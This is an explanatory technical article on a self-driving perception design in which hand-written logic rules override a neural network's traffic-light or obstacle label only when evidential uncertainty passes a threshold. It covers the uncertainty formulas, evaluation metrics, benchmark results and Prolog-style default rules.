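# Rule-based reasoning that overrides a driving network only when the network is uncertain

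## What does it mean for rules to override a driving network only when it is unsure?

Self-driving cars use neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples, to extract information about the road from camera images, such as the position of a car or the colour of a traffic light. Some experimental systems add hand-written logical rules that can correct the network. In one version, the rules run only on the minority of images for which the network outputs high uncertainty.

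Suppose a car approaches a junction in heavy rain. The light is red, but the image is blurred, and the network that classifies traffic lights returns "go" with high uncertainty. Other networks in the car detect a stream of vehicles crossing the junction from one side. Under one of the system's rules, this is a sign that the car's light is red, because so many drivers are unlikely to be breaking the law at once. The system therefore discards "go" and reports a red light.

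In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026), Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas applied rules to a network's output in CARLA, an open driving simulator. In a rainy recording, the network missed the red light on several frames, and the rules, which ran on every frame, caught the error. The paper uses a separate picture of a junction to explain the inference from cross traffic. The group made the rules wait for a signal of uncertainty only in a further set of tests.

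### The gate as a formula

The Dallas study describes its mechanism in prose, but a formula makes the order of decisions plain. Take a frame *x*, meaning the camera images from one moment. Let *f(x)* be the network's label, *u(x)* its uncertainty, *τ* the threshold and *r(x)* the conclusion of the rules. The output *y(x)* is then

$$
y(x)=\begin{cases}
f(x) & \text{if } u(x)\le\tau\\
r(x) & \text{if } u(x)>\tau \text{ and a rule applies}\\
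f(x) & \text{if } u(x)>\tau \text{ and no rule applies}
\end{cases}
$$

The method has four parts. The first is the network, which produces a label. For traffic lights, it takes the front camera image and outputs whether a red light requires the ego vehicle (the car that carries the system) to stop. The second is the uncertainty estimate, a number that measures how unsure the network is about that label. The third is the gate, which compares this number with a threshold for each frame and contains no information about traffic. The fourth is the symbolic layer, a program of rules that takes the networks' outputs as facts and draws conclusions from them. An override happens when the symbolic layer's conclusion replaces the network's label.

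"Unsure" therefore means only that the uncertainty value has passed a threshold the designers chose. The formula relies on that value tracking real mistakes, which has to be tested empirically. The formula's first line lets a wrong label through if its uncertainty value is low.

A rule applies only on an eligible frame, one where the system can check the rule's conditions and finds them met. For traffic lights, Kimbrell and colleagues require a nearby junction and at least one case of collective behaviour, meaning several nearby vehicles doing the same thing in the same place within a short time. An empty road at night has no such group, so the network's label stands, however high its uncertainty. Applying rules only when the network is uncertain therefore does not by itself make a car more cautious.

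The evidence the rules receive also matters. The Dallas group gave the symbolic layer information about vehicles, lanes, junctions, and what the surrounding drivers were doing, but withheld the network's prediction about the traffic light. The rules can therefore contradict the light detector without relying on it. They still depend on the car's cameras, though, and rain heavy enough to hide a traffic light may also hide some of the traffic.

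If the threshold is above every value that *u(x)* can take, the gate never opens and the network works alone, which is the baseline. If it is below every such value, the rules run on all frames as an always-active layer. Setting the threshold between these extremes assumes that the network's mistakes cluster where its uncertainty is high.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. If water on the lens has smeared red and green into one grey patch, the image no longer contains the color information, and more training images would not restore it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training experience. A network trained without any images of cows should report high epistemic uncertainty when a cow stands in the road, and adding pictures of cows to the training data would fix this. Such an input is out of distribution, meaning it is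 unlike anything in the training data.

Kimbrell and colleagues attribute aleatoric uncertainty to "randomness in the model", but they use the term in its usual sense. In the gated traffic-light tests, they added noise to the light detector and used aleatoric uncertainty to decide when the rules would override the network. In the obstacle tests, they placed animals absent from the training set on the road and used epistemic uncertainty instead.

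The choice of uncertainty measure determines which failures can trigger the rules. The two measures are harder to separate on a real road than in a simulator, because one cause can raise both. For example, rain blurs the images reaching a network that was trained only in sunshine, and the network also has no training data from wet days.

### Counting the mistakes

To judge whether overrides help, researchers compare the system's labels with the truth, frame by frame. "Positive" means that the thing in question is present, here a red light that the car must obey. Take an invented recording of 100 frames, with the network working alone:

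| | System reports red | System reports no red |
|---|---|---|
| Light is red (40 frames) | 24 | 16 |
| Light is not red (60 frames) | 3 | 57 |

Precision is the share of positive reports that are right (24 of 27, or 89 percent). Recall is the share of real red lights the system finds (24 of 40, or 60 percent). Accuracy is the share of all frames labeled correctly (81 of 100). The false alarm rate is the share of truly negative frames the system labels positive (3 of 60, or 5 percent).

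A missed red light can put a car in front of crossing traffic, while a false alarm makes it brake unnecessarily, which is a nuisance at best and can cause a rear-end collision at worst. Accuracy counts both errors equally, even though their consequences differ. It can also be high for a network that fails to detect rare things. If an animal appears in 5 frames out of 100, a network that never reports one is 95 percent accurate but has a recall of zero.

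Suppose the rules correct 12 of the 16 missed red lights but also turn 3 of the 57 correct "no red" labels into false alarms. Recall and accuracy both rise to 90 percent, while precision falls to 86 percent and the false alarm rate doubles to 10 percent. With only two possible labels, every override either corrects a wrong label or introduces an error, so accuracy rises exactly when corrections outnumber new errors.

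Overriding the network improves results only if the rules are right more often than the network on the frames where the two disagree. The design doesn't guarantee this, although Kimbrell and colleagues state that their approach will always show an improvement. The study reports accuracy, precision, recall and the F-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), but not the false alarm rate, where a rule that fires too often would show up first.

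### Designs that look similar

Many driving systems contain rules, but most do not wait for the network to be unsure before applying them. Some apply them all the time. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a monitor that continuously checks the distance to other vehicles and the speed limit, and can trigger emergency braking when the car breaks a rule by crossing a set value. Such a monitor offers little protection in the rain case, since a car can run a red light at a lawful speed and a proper distance from the car in front.

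Other systems apply a rule when they recognise the situation it was written for. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate more than a thousand driving rules in advance and kept about 100 that CARLA could execute. One slows the car sharply in heavy rain, another slows it where it cannot observe cross traffic, and a third can stop it at a red light. If the detector mistakes a red light for "go", the red-light rule is not triggered, although the heavy-rain rule would still slow the car in heavy rain. Uncertainty about perception is one term in the system's risk score, with a weight of 0.2 against 0.5 for collision risk, but it does not determine whether the rules run.

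A third approach also uses uncertainty as the trigger but hands the problem to a person. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, said in a Fortune (2025) report that developers generally program autonomous vehicles to stop and ask for remote assistance when unsure. The robotaxi company Waymo (2025) says its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but may request a confirmation check. On the Saturday of a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion in some places.

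That backlog is a reason to put the fallback on board. Each car can run its own copy of a rule program, whereas a bad night increases the demand for human helpers everywhere at once. But a human can handle situations that no rule covers, where the Dallas gate returns the network's label.

### How the rules came to wait for the network

The design grew out of a more ambitious one from the same university. *AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) proposed using rules for every driving decision. Machine learning would describe the scene, and a logic program would then choose whether to brake, accelerate, cruise, turn or change lanes. The group had catalogued 35 rules, each with exceptions. For example, the car should change lanes to pass an obstacle unless the next lane is occupied. They wrote that such a system would in theory never make a wrong decision if the rules and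 the input were correct.

The rain case does not meet that condition. If the network wrongly detects a green light, even a correct rule about green lights sends the car into the junction. The 2021 tests could reveal little about this weakness because the runtime trials used hand-annotated scenes from KITTI, a collection of real road recordings. Kothawade and colleagues did recognize the problem. They sketched a rule that would reject an 85 mph reading of a 35 mph sign on a city street, and suggested that their program could cross-check the decisions of machine-learning systems.

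That suggestion became the main idea of Kimbrell's doctoral research in 2025. The rules only corrected the network's perception, on every eligible frame, and left the driving to the rest of the system. With this narrower task, nobody has to write rules for all of driving, and engineers can add or edit a rule without retraining the network.

Kimbrell and colleagues introduced the gate in their 2026 study, which they first presented in Rende, Italy, in September 2025 and which went online on 7 January 2026. They presented it as a technical communication. Gebser, Inclezan and colleagues (2025), in *Proceedings 41st International Conference on Logic Programming*, describe this category as including work comparable to short papers and good work that reviewers considered still in progress. Three reviewers assessed each contribution.

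They say the gate is for efficiency, because it lets the car get help with difficult frames without keeping the rules active all the time. They do not present it as a way to make the corrections more accurate. The older system, AUTO-DISCERN, shows why a designer might want to limit how often the rules run. On the KITTI city scenes it needed 413 milliseconds per frame on average and 873 at worst, on an ordinary processor, and its makers planned for only one snapshot a second. But AUTO-DISCERN made every driving decision. A few rules about junctions and lane changes may take far less time to run, and the faster they run, the weaker the case for a gate on grounds of efficiency alone.

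Kimbrell and colleagues also borrow psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They place perception and map-building in System 1, and planning and control in System 2. Their system does not quite follow this division, since it uses slow reasoning to repair perception. The analogy fits the gate better than the division of tasks, because the fast process handles ordinary frames and the slow one is used when the fast one has difficulty.

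Other researchers now apply the same fast and slow scheme to much larger models, and some doubt that uncertainty is the right trigger. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a large vision-language model on a remote server as the slow part. They point out that a network may be very unsure about a distant object that doesn't affect the car's path, yet quite sure about a nearby one that it has wrong. Their system therefore simulates several plausible versions of the scene, plans a path through each, and calls the large model only if finding out which version is right should lead to a better plan. In the CARLA simulator, this halved the unnecessary calls compared with calling at fixed intervals.

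The Dallas gate has no such test, so it will call the rules about a blurred light even if the car will turn off before reaching it. When the program on board is small, that unnecessary call takes little computation. The objection about confident mistakes is the more serious of the two, because saving computation doesn't make up for a red light that the rules never checked.

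## How does the network report that it is unsure?

The gate needs one number per frame that rises when the network's label is likely to be wrong. The last step of an ordinary classifier, a function called softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities. A designer could treat a low top probability as a warning, but softmax divides all of the probability among the classes the network knows, even when the image belongs to none of them.

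In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) rotated a handwritten digit 1 and fed it to a standard network at each angle. The network assigned high probability to the label 2 between 60 and 100 degrees, and to the label 5 between 110 and 130 degrees. With their method, evidential deep learning, the uncertainty rose after about 50 degrees. Kimbrell and colleagues use this method for both the traffic-light detector and the top-down road map.

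### From evidence to two uncertainties

An evidential network differs from an ordinary classifier only in its final step, where it replaces softmax with another function, usually ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each output is an amount of evidence for one class, roughly a count of the training experience that supports that class. These amounts need not add up to one, and they can all be close to zero.

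Adding 1 to the amount of evidence for each class gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. With two classes, "red" and "not red", an ordinary network outputs a single probability of red, such as 0.7, while a Dirichlet distribution spreads weight over every value that probability could have. With no evidence, the distribution is flat, so 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are equally plausible. As evidence accumulates, it narrows to a peak. The balance of evidence between the classes sets the peak's position, and the total evidence sets its width.

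With *C* classes, Kimbrell and colleagues calculate the class probabilities and both uncertainties from α:

$$
p_c=\frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_{i=1}^{C}\alpha_i},\qquad
u^{\text{alea}}=-\max_c p_c,\qquad
u^{\text{epis}}=\frac{C}{\sum_{i=1}^{C}\alpha_i}
$$

The aleatoric value is always negative. It runs from −1, when one class has all the probability, up to −1/*C*, when the classes share it equally. The epistemic value lies between 0 and 1 and falls as total evidence grows. Three cases with two classes show how they behave:

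| Evidence (red, not red) | α | Probability of red | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | (9, 1) | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| (40, 40) | (41, 41) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.024 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The first row is a fairly clear red light. The second could be a blurred image that resembles many training images of both kinds, and the third could be an image unlike any in the training data. An ordinary network would output 0.5 for both the second and the third, so nobody could tell from the output whether the image was blurred or unfamiliar.

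Neither uncertainty is enough alone. The epistemic value depends only on the total evidence, not on which class it supports. *Invascal* (Turacan, Reichert and colleagues, 2026), a study of driving networks that read LiDAR (laser range) scans, gives the example of α = (50, 50, 1) and α = (100, 1, 1). The first is a tie between two classes and the second clearly favors one, yet both have an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.03.

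The aleatoric value has the opposite weakness, since it is −0.5 for both the smeared image and the unfamiliar one. The robot-mapping paper *E2-BKI* (2025) splits each class probability into a belief, which comes from the evidence, and an equal share of the epistemic uncertainty. In the first row of the table, the 0.9 for red is 0.8 of belief plus half of the 0.2 of epistemic uncertainty. With two classes, the top probability therefore cannot exceed 1 minus half the epistemic uncertainty. This means that high epistemic uncertainty always produces a high aleatoric value, which can also occur when there is almost no epistemic uncertainty.

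A stricter definition avoids some of this overlap. The review *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy (spread) of the predictions from all the models that are plausible given the data. In the Dirichlet cases, the smeared image scores 0.687 and the unfamiliar one 0.5, out of a maximum of 0.693. By this definition, the Dallas formula measures something closer to total uncertainty. That may be an advantage for a gate on traffic lights, because the rules could help whatever the source of the uncertainty.

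### The missing 1

Kimbrell and colleagues print α as the output of ReLU, without the added 1. Taken literally, this changes the first row of the table to a probability of exactly 1 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.25. It barely affects the second row, where the epistemic uncertainty becomes 0.025. In the third row both formulas divide by zero, so the network has no class probabilities for the kind of image the epistemic measure is meant to identify. Small positive evidence can also push the epistemic uncertainty far above its intended maximum of 1. Evidence of 0.1 for each class, for example, would give a value of 10.

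This is probably an error in the write-up. Two members of the team, Tianhao Wang and Feng Chen, also co-wrote *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same two uncertainty formulas and includes the 1 in its formula for α.

### How training produces the evidence

Nobody can label an image with the correct amount of evidence. The network has to learn it from ordinary class labels, through the loss, a number that training pushes down. For one image, the version that Sensoy and colleagues chose is

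$$
\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left[(y_j-p_j)^2+\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{S+1}\right]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde{\alpha})\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)
$$

Here *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *S* is the sum of the α values. The first term is the squared gap between the label and the predicted probability. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as evidence grows. The last term penalises evidence for the wrong classes. It removes the evidence for the correct class, leaving α̃, and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the resulting distribution is from the flat one, which represents no evidence. The weight of this term, λ, rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, because a full penalty from the start could drive the network to output no evidence before it had learned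 anything.

Suppose the light is red and the penalty has its full weight. Evidence of (8, 0), all for the correct class, gives a loss of about 0.04, no evidence gives 0.67, and evidence of (0, 8), all for the wrong class, gives 2.94. Because no evidence gives a much lower loss than strong evidence for the wrong class, training pushes the evidence towards zero on images that the network cannot get right.

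That also affects ambiguous images. If a blurred picture is equally likely to have either label, evidence of (40, 40) would describe it well, but the loss would be 3.24. The loss is lowest at about 0.12 units of evidence for each class, where the epistemic uncertainty is about 0.9, compared with 0.024 at (40, 40). This training therefore separates noise from unfamiliarity less cleanly than the formulas do, and a gate on epistemic uncertainty may open for blurred images as well as for unfamiliar objects.

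The loss in the Dallas paper has two more mistakes. It omits the square in the first term, so the differences between the labels and the probabilities sum to zero, because each set adds up to one. It also penalizes all the evidence, including evidence for the correct class. Together, these mistakes remove the labels from the loss, so a network trained with it could not learn what a red light looks like. The Dallas detector did learn, so the team must have used a different loss, most likely the original. Sensoy and colleagues' formula or the group's published code would be a better starting point for anyone rebuilding the system.

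### The cost of asking

Two older methods estimate epistemic uncertainty by comparing several predictions for the same image. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting values, and the uncertainty estimate is how much their predictions disagree. Dropout sampling runs one network repeatedly, switching off a random part of it each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. Kimbrell and colleagues rejected both methods as needing too much memory and computation for real-time driving.

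Yu and colleagues compared the running times on Lift-Splat-Shoot, the network that the Dallas study uses for its road map. It combines images from several cameras into a view from above. On one graphics processor, the evidential version took 55 milliseconds per run, and a method that only post-processes an ordinary network's scores took 54. An ensemble of three took 147 milliseconds and needed 30 hours of training instead of 10. Ten dropout passes took 457 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than six metres in that time, compared with less than a metre in 55 milliseconds.

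This extra computation matters more for a gate than for most other uses, because the gate has to estimate uncertainty on every frame to avoid running the rules on most of them. A gate that multiplied the computation needed for perception by eight would defeat its purpose.

### Noisy lights and unseen animals

Aleatoric uncertainty suits the gated traffic-light tests because the network's uncertainty in them came from added noise, not from a lack of traffic lights in the training data. Kimbrell and colleagues found that frames with wrong labels often had higher aleatoric uncertainty, a pattern the gate depends on.

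The gate should use epistemic uncertainty because the animals were missing from the training data. Aleatoric uncertainty would probably rise for an animal too, but it would also rise along every blurred edge between a car and the road, so a gate that responded to it would open constantly.

The animal tests also raise a practical problem, because the gate needs a single uncertainty value per frame. The traffic-light detector outputs one value per image, but the top-down map has one for every pixel, and the paper does not explain how the team reduced these to a single number.

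How the pixel uncertainties are combined into one figure could decide whether the gate works. The Dallas map covers 100 by 100 metres in 500 by 500 pixels, so each pixel is 20 centimetres across. An animal two metres long and one metre wide fills about 50 of the 250,000 pixels. If those pixels have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.9 and all the others 0.1, the average over the map is 0.1002, compared with 0.1 on an empty road, and no sensible threshold could separate the two. Using the highest pixel value would detect the animal, but a single faulty pixel anywhere on the map would also open the gate. Averaging over a strip 4 metres wide and 20 metres long in front of the car would raise the figure to 0.12, which is easier to detect. This would suit the Dallas tests, which counted only animals directly ahead, but it would miss a deer about to step onto the road from the side.

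*NRSeg* (2025), a paper on top-down segmentation, notes that evidential learning also requires the map's classes to be mutually exclusive, which is why earlier top-down work handled one category at a time. On a real road the categories overlap, since a car can stand on a lane marking that is itself part of the drivable area. The Dallas team used four classes and took the correct labels from a simulated camera 50 metres above the car. The camera records only the topmost surface at each point, so each point belongs to only one class.

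### How well the signal finds mistakes and strange objects

Yu and colleagues built the first benchmark for uncertainty in top-down maps. It shares authors and a university with the Dallas study, so it is not an independent check, but it is the closest available test of the same tools, and they did not do well. The benchmark compares five methods: softmax entropy (how evenly an ordinary network spreads its probabilities), an "energy" score calculated from the raw outputs, ensembles, dropout sampling and evidential networks. The team ran them with three map networks on CARLA and on two collections of real driving data, nuScenes and Lyft. In the main tests, the networks had to separate vehicles from everything else.

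The CARLA part covers five towns and ten kinds of weather. The basic training set has 40,000 frames without strange objects. The test set has 2,000 frames with deer, which fill only 0.07 percent of the pixels, or about 28 of the 40,000 pixels in each of the benchmark's 200 by 200 maps.

Two scores measure how well an uncertainty value separates target pixels from ordinary ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen target pixel has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUPR is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. A high AUPR is much harder to reach when targets are rare, and guessing would score only about 0.0007 on the deer.

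The evidential method has no clear advantage in detecting misclassified pixels, which aleatoric uncertainty is meant to flag. With Lift-Splat-Shoot on CARLA, the standard evidential network had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.93 for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. Yu and colleagues designed a new loss that raised the evidential network's AUROC to 0.91. AUPR was between 0.25 and 0.32 for every method. If traffic lights behave like map pixels, which nobody has tested, the Dallas team could have used an ordinary network's top probability for its traffic-light gate and lost little.

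Unfamiliar objects were far harder to find. These are the CARLA results for deer with the same map network. The last column is the share of ordinary pixels that also exceed the threshold when it is low enough to catch 95 percent of the deer pixels:

| Method | Stand-in animals in training | AUROC | AUPR | Ordinary pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | no | 0.69 | 0.002 | 78% |
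| Ensemble of three | no | 0.49 | 0.0007 | 97% |
| Dropout sampling | no | 0.44 | 0.0006 | 97% |
| Evidential, standard loss | no | 0.62 | 0.002 | 80% |
| Evidential, standard loss | yes | 0.89 | 0.147 | 27% |
| Evidential, Yu and colleagues' full method | yes | 0.96 | 0.204 | 18% |

No method worked without help. Ensembles and dropout did no better than guessing, and the evidential network did slightly worse than the ordinary softmax it was meant to improve on. The evidential method assumes that networks will generalise in a way that produces little evidence for unfamiliar inputs, but its formulas don't guarantee this.

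The large gain came from adding frames with bears, horses, cows and elephants to the training data as stand-ins for deer. The researchers trained the network to output a flat Dirichlet distribution, meaning no evidence, on the pixels showing these animals. With the standard loss, this raised the AUPR for deer about 85-fold.

The full method adds two changes. The standard loss in this benchmark, which is related to the one above, keeps falling as evidence for a correct answer grows, and this makes the network overconfident. The new loss gives less weight to examples on which the network is already confident, and a further factor gives more weight to examples with little evidence. Both changes helped, but much less than the stand-ins did.

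Even the best row would be hard to use in a car. A threshold that catches 95 percent of the deer pixels also flags about 7,200 ordinary pixels per frame, against 28 that belong to deer. Yu and colleagues noticed that ordinary pixels close to a strange object tend to have high epistemic uncertainty too. False alarms of this kind matter less for a gate than for a detector, since uncertainty around a deer is still a reason to call the rules. False alarms spread across an empty map would be a bigger problem, but the scores do not distinguish them from false alarms near an object.

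Deer also resemble horses and cows. When the researchers kept the same stand-ins but tested with kangaroos, the full method's AUPR fell to 0.11 and the share of ordinary pixels it flagged doubled to 37 percent. Real roads can also contain objects that resemble cows even less than kangaroos do, such as mattresses and fallen trees.

Bad weather also weakened the uncertainty signal. The team tested a second map network, trained on clean images with stand-ins, on nuScenes-C, a version of nuScenes that Xie and colleagues had corrupted with artificial snow and other disturbances. In the heaviest snow, the standard evidential network's AUROC for misclassified pixels dropped from 0.92 to 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The full method's AUROC fell less, from 0.93 to 0.75. The uncertainty estimate is thus least reliable in conditions where a gate that depends on it is supposed to open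 more often.

Yu and colleagues tried detecting strange objects in the camera images and then transferring the result to the map. Even with the exact correspondence between the two views that the CARLA simulator provides, the AUPR fell from 47 percent in the camera image to 7 percent on the map. They suggest that this happens because the flagged region is usually larger than the animal, and perspective stretches the excess across the ground.

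This makes the Dallas animal result harder to interpret. Kimbrell and colleagues write that frames with animals in front of the car had high epistemic uncertainty, but they mention no stand-ins in training, and the benchmark's version of the same map network barely found deer when trained without them. The two results may be compatible, because an animal directly ahead is larger and closer than most of the benchmark's deer, and the Dallas method needs only one good summary number per frame, not 28 correct pixels. The team concedes that its imperfect uncertainty estimate failed to trigger the rules on some frames with animals.

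### Newer estimates

Some recent work tries to repair the evidential method, and some replaces it. Turacan and colleagues argue that a single set of outputs should not determine both the preferred class and the amount of evidence. They split the end of the network into one part that ranks the classes and another that outputs a single number for the strength of the evidence. Training adjusts this strength so that 1 minus the epistemic uncertainty moves towards the probability that the first part gave to the correct class. In their example, the first part gives the leading class a probability of 0.90. The final probability is 0.48 with a strength of 1 and 0.85 with a strength of 30, while the order of the classes stays the same.

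They tested this with two different networks on three LiDAR datasets, one of them rural and rainy. The probabilities matched actual error rates better than those from ordinary training, with little extra computation. Accuracy stayed competitive, whereas earlier evidential methods often lowered it. This matters for a gated system because a less accurate network makes the rules look more useful than they are. The experiments covered only objects from known classes, so they don't show whether the method would flag an object from an unknown class, such as a deer.

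*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Oxford Brookes University, replaces the Dirichlet distribution with networks that assign belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes. A network can therefore put weight on "red or green" without dividing it between the two. The thesis reports better detection of out-of-distribution images than with traditional approaches, and applies the method to classifying the weather for autonomous racing cars.

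## What do the rules conclude once they are called?

Before any rule can apply, other parts of the Dallas system must turn the camera images into facts such as "car 7 is going straight across the junction". Most of this work must happen on every frame, whether or not the gate opens.

### From six cameras to a list of facts

Kimbrell and colleagues mounted six simulated cameras on top of the car, 60 degrees apart. Each covers 90 degrees, so neighbouring views overlap. Lift-Splat-Shoot builds the top-down map from the six images and labels every pixel as vehicle, drivable area, lane marking or other.

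A second network labels what each vehicle is doing. The system first shifts and rotates the map to put that vehicle in the centre, pointing up. The network then assigns one of six labels: change lane left, change lane right, follow the lane, go straight, turn left or turn right. The last three apply only at a junction. The team took the training labels from the path each vehicle went on to drive, so a car that turned right is labelled as turning right from the start of the turn to its end.

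The program next looks for collective behaviour. For each label, it collects the points where vehicles began that behaviour during the past 20 seconds. It then runs DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm that links points within a set distance of each other, called eps, and keeps the groups that reach a minimum size. The team set eps to 2.7 and the minimum size to two, so two points within 2.7 of each other form a group, and another point joins if it is within 2.7 of any member.

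The paper gives no unit for eps. If eps is in metres, like CARLA's positions, it is less than the length of a car and the width of most lanes. Two cars can hardly start a manoeuvre that close together at the same moment, so a group will usually be vehicles that passed the same spot one after another.

The 20-second history limits how much computation the gate can save. The groups have to be ready when the gate opens, so the system must label behaviour continuously, running the second network separately for each vehicle in range. The gate can skip only the evaluation of the rules, which is probably the step that needs the least computation.

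### Default rules and missing proof

The system writes its results as facts in Prolog, a programming language for logic. A vehicle fact holds the frame number, an identifier, the behaviour label, the velocity, the direction the vehicle faces and its coordinates. A junction fact holds a frame number, an identifier and coordinates. In plain notation, one of the red-light rules reads:

```
The light is red in this frame IF
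    there is a junction, AND
    a group of vehicles is going straight across it, AND
    there is NO PROOF that the ego vehicle belongs to the group
```

This is a default rule, meaning one that normally holds but has exceptions. Kothawade and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a car on the road and assumes that it has a driver, then drops the assumption on learning that it is a robotaxi. With default rules, unlike in classical logic, a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. This suits driving, where the scene changes from one frame to the next.

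*Conversational AI* (2019), a paper on answering questions with the same kind of logic, distinguishes weak exceptions from strong ones. A weak exception only blocks the default conclusion, while a strong one establishes the opposite. The red-light rule has a weak exception, so if the ego vehicle belongs to the group, the rule no longer supports a red light but doesn't prove a green one.

The words "no proof" refer to negation as failure. Prolog tries to prove a statement from the facts it has and treats the statement as false if it can't. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the danger with a bus at a railway crossing. One rule lets the bus cross if there is proof that no train is coming, for instance from working track sensors. The other lets it cross if there is no proof that a train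 is coming. If a sensor breaks, the bus waits under the first rule but may cross in front of a train under the second.

Gopal Gupta co-wrote both that paper and the Dallas study, so he knew the problem well. AUTO-DISCERN ran on the logic system that Arias and colleagues describe, which supports both kinds of negation. The rules printed in the 2026 study use only the weaker kind, so a gap in the networks' output can count as evidence.

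### Inferring a red light

Here is an invented frame in which the network has missed a red light. Positions are in metres.

```
Facts        There is a junction ahead.
             Car 7 began going straight at (12.0, 3.1), 9 seconds ago.
             Car 9 began going straight at (12.4, 2.2), 4 seconds ago.
Grouping     The starting points are 1.0 apart, so cars 7 and 9 form a group.
Rule         Junction: yes.
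             Group crossing in front: yes.
             Ego vehicle in the group: no proof, so treated as false.
Conclusion   The light is red.
Network      No red light.
Output       The light is red.
```

The earlier version of the rule, printed in Kimbrell's *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025), had no check on the ego vehicle. It required only a junction and a group moving in some direction. If the ego vehicle followed two cars through a green light, that group could satisfy the rule, and the program would wrongly conclude that the light was red. The new condition prevents this error as long as the program recognises that the ego vehicle belongs to the group. The 2026 paper shortens its printed rules, and the omitted conditions presumably compare the group's direction with the ego vehicle's. Otherwise, cars going the same way in the next lane would also count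 as cross traffic.

A group of two crossing cars is weak evidence that the light is red, because drivers often follow the car in front and a police officer can wave a whole queue through. If drivers acted independently and one in a hundred ran a given red light, two in a row would run it once in 10,000 times. When an officer is waving the queue through, "red" is the wrong label, but stopping is still right.

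The strength of the evidence also depends on how the simulated traffic behaves. *Traffic manager*, CARLA's documentation for the program that drives the other cars, describes a setting for how often each car ignores traffic lights. Its example gives each car a random value between 0 and 50 percent. With settings like these, two cars crossing on red would be an ordinary event.

A second rule needs only one other vehicle:

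```
Facts        There is a junction ahead.
             Car 4 is first in line at the traffic light.
             Car 4 is in front of the ego vehicle and is not moving.
Conclusion   The light is red.
```

Car 4 might instead have broken down at a green light, or be waiting for a pedestrian or for space beyond the junction. The rule would then produce a false alarm, but this would have little effect on driving because the ego vehicle has to stop behind car 4 anyway. The error would matter more if another part of the ego vehicle used the label, for example to decide whether to overtake a stranded vehicle or wait behind it.

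Both rules respond late when the light changes. After the ego vehicle's light turns red, cross traffic needs a moment to start, and the crossing rule cannot correct a network that still outputs "go" until two cars have entered the junction and formed a group. Yet a car is most likely to meet traffic that has just begun to move right after the light changes. When the light turns green, a group that crossed several seconds earlier may remain in the 20-second window. Kimbrell and colleagues excluded the first few frames after each change to green from their evaluation of the rules, to give a new group time to form.

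The rules also depend on how well the networks detect the other cars, because they need at least two crossing cars to form a group. Suppose the system finds and correctly labels each crossing car with a probability of 90 percent. If only two cars cross, it gets both right 81 percent of the time. If rain lowers the probability to 60 percent per car, the chance of forming a group drops to 36 percent. With five cars crossing, it would be 91 percent even in the rain. These figures assume that the errors are independent and the cars start close enough together, but they show why the method works better in dense traffic. The paper mentions no noise in the map for the gated tests, so the crossing cars probably stayed as visible as before.

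Some of the facts the rules use may not come from the cameras. Kimbrell and colleagues write that the deep-learning model supplies the junctions and the other objects, but the map's four classes include neither junctions nor traffic lights. The rule about a stopped car also depends on which vehicle is first in line. To label its training data, the team wrote a function that finds this vehicle in CARLA, and the rule may use the same information. A real car could take junctions from a stored map, but it would have to identify the first vehicle in line itself.

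### Inferring an obstacle

The obstacle rule starts from a group of vehicles that change lane in the same place. If nothing in the facts explains the change, the program concludes that there may be an obstacle ahead that the network has not detected:

```
Facts        Cars 3 and 5 moved from the right lane to the left.
             Their lane changes began 2 metres apart.
             The current frame falls within the group's time span.
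Exceptions   Abnormal obstacle: no proof.
             Junction: no proof.
Conclusion   There may be an undetected obstacle ahead.
```

A junction counts as an explanation because drivers often change lane before turning. The paper does not define the other exception, which is probably a check for an obstacle the system already knows about. The printed rule is named "explainable lane change", although its conditions hold only when the program finds no explanation. The accompanying text describes the logic correctly, so the name is probably a mistake.

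This rule can reveal something that no sensor on the car has detected. If a lorry blocks the car's view of a stranded vehicle, the drivers ahead can still see it, and their lane changes are evidence that it is there.

Suppose cars 3 and 5 are on a motorway and move right to take the next exit. The facts have the same form, with "right" in place of "left". If the system does not classify the exit as a junction, both exceptions fail again and the program reports an obstacle where there is none. The always-active obstacle tests could not expose this weakness because every frame in those recordings contained an obstruction.

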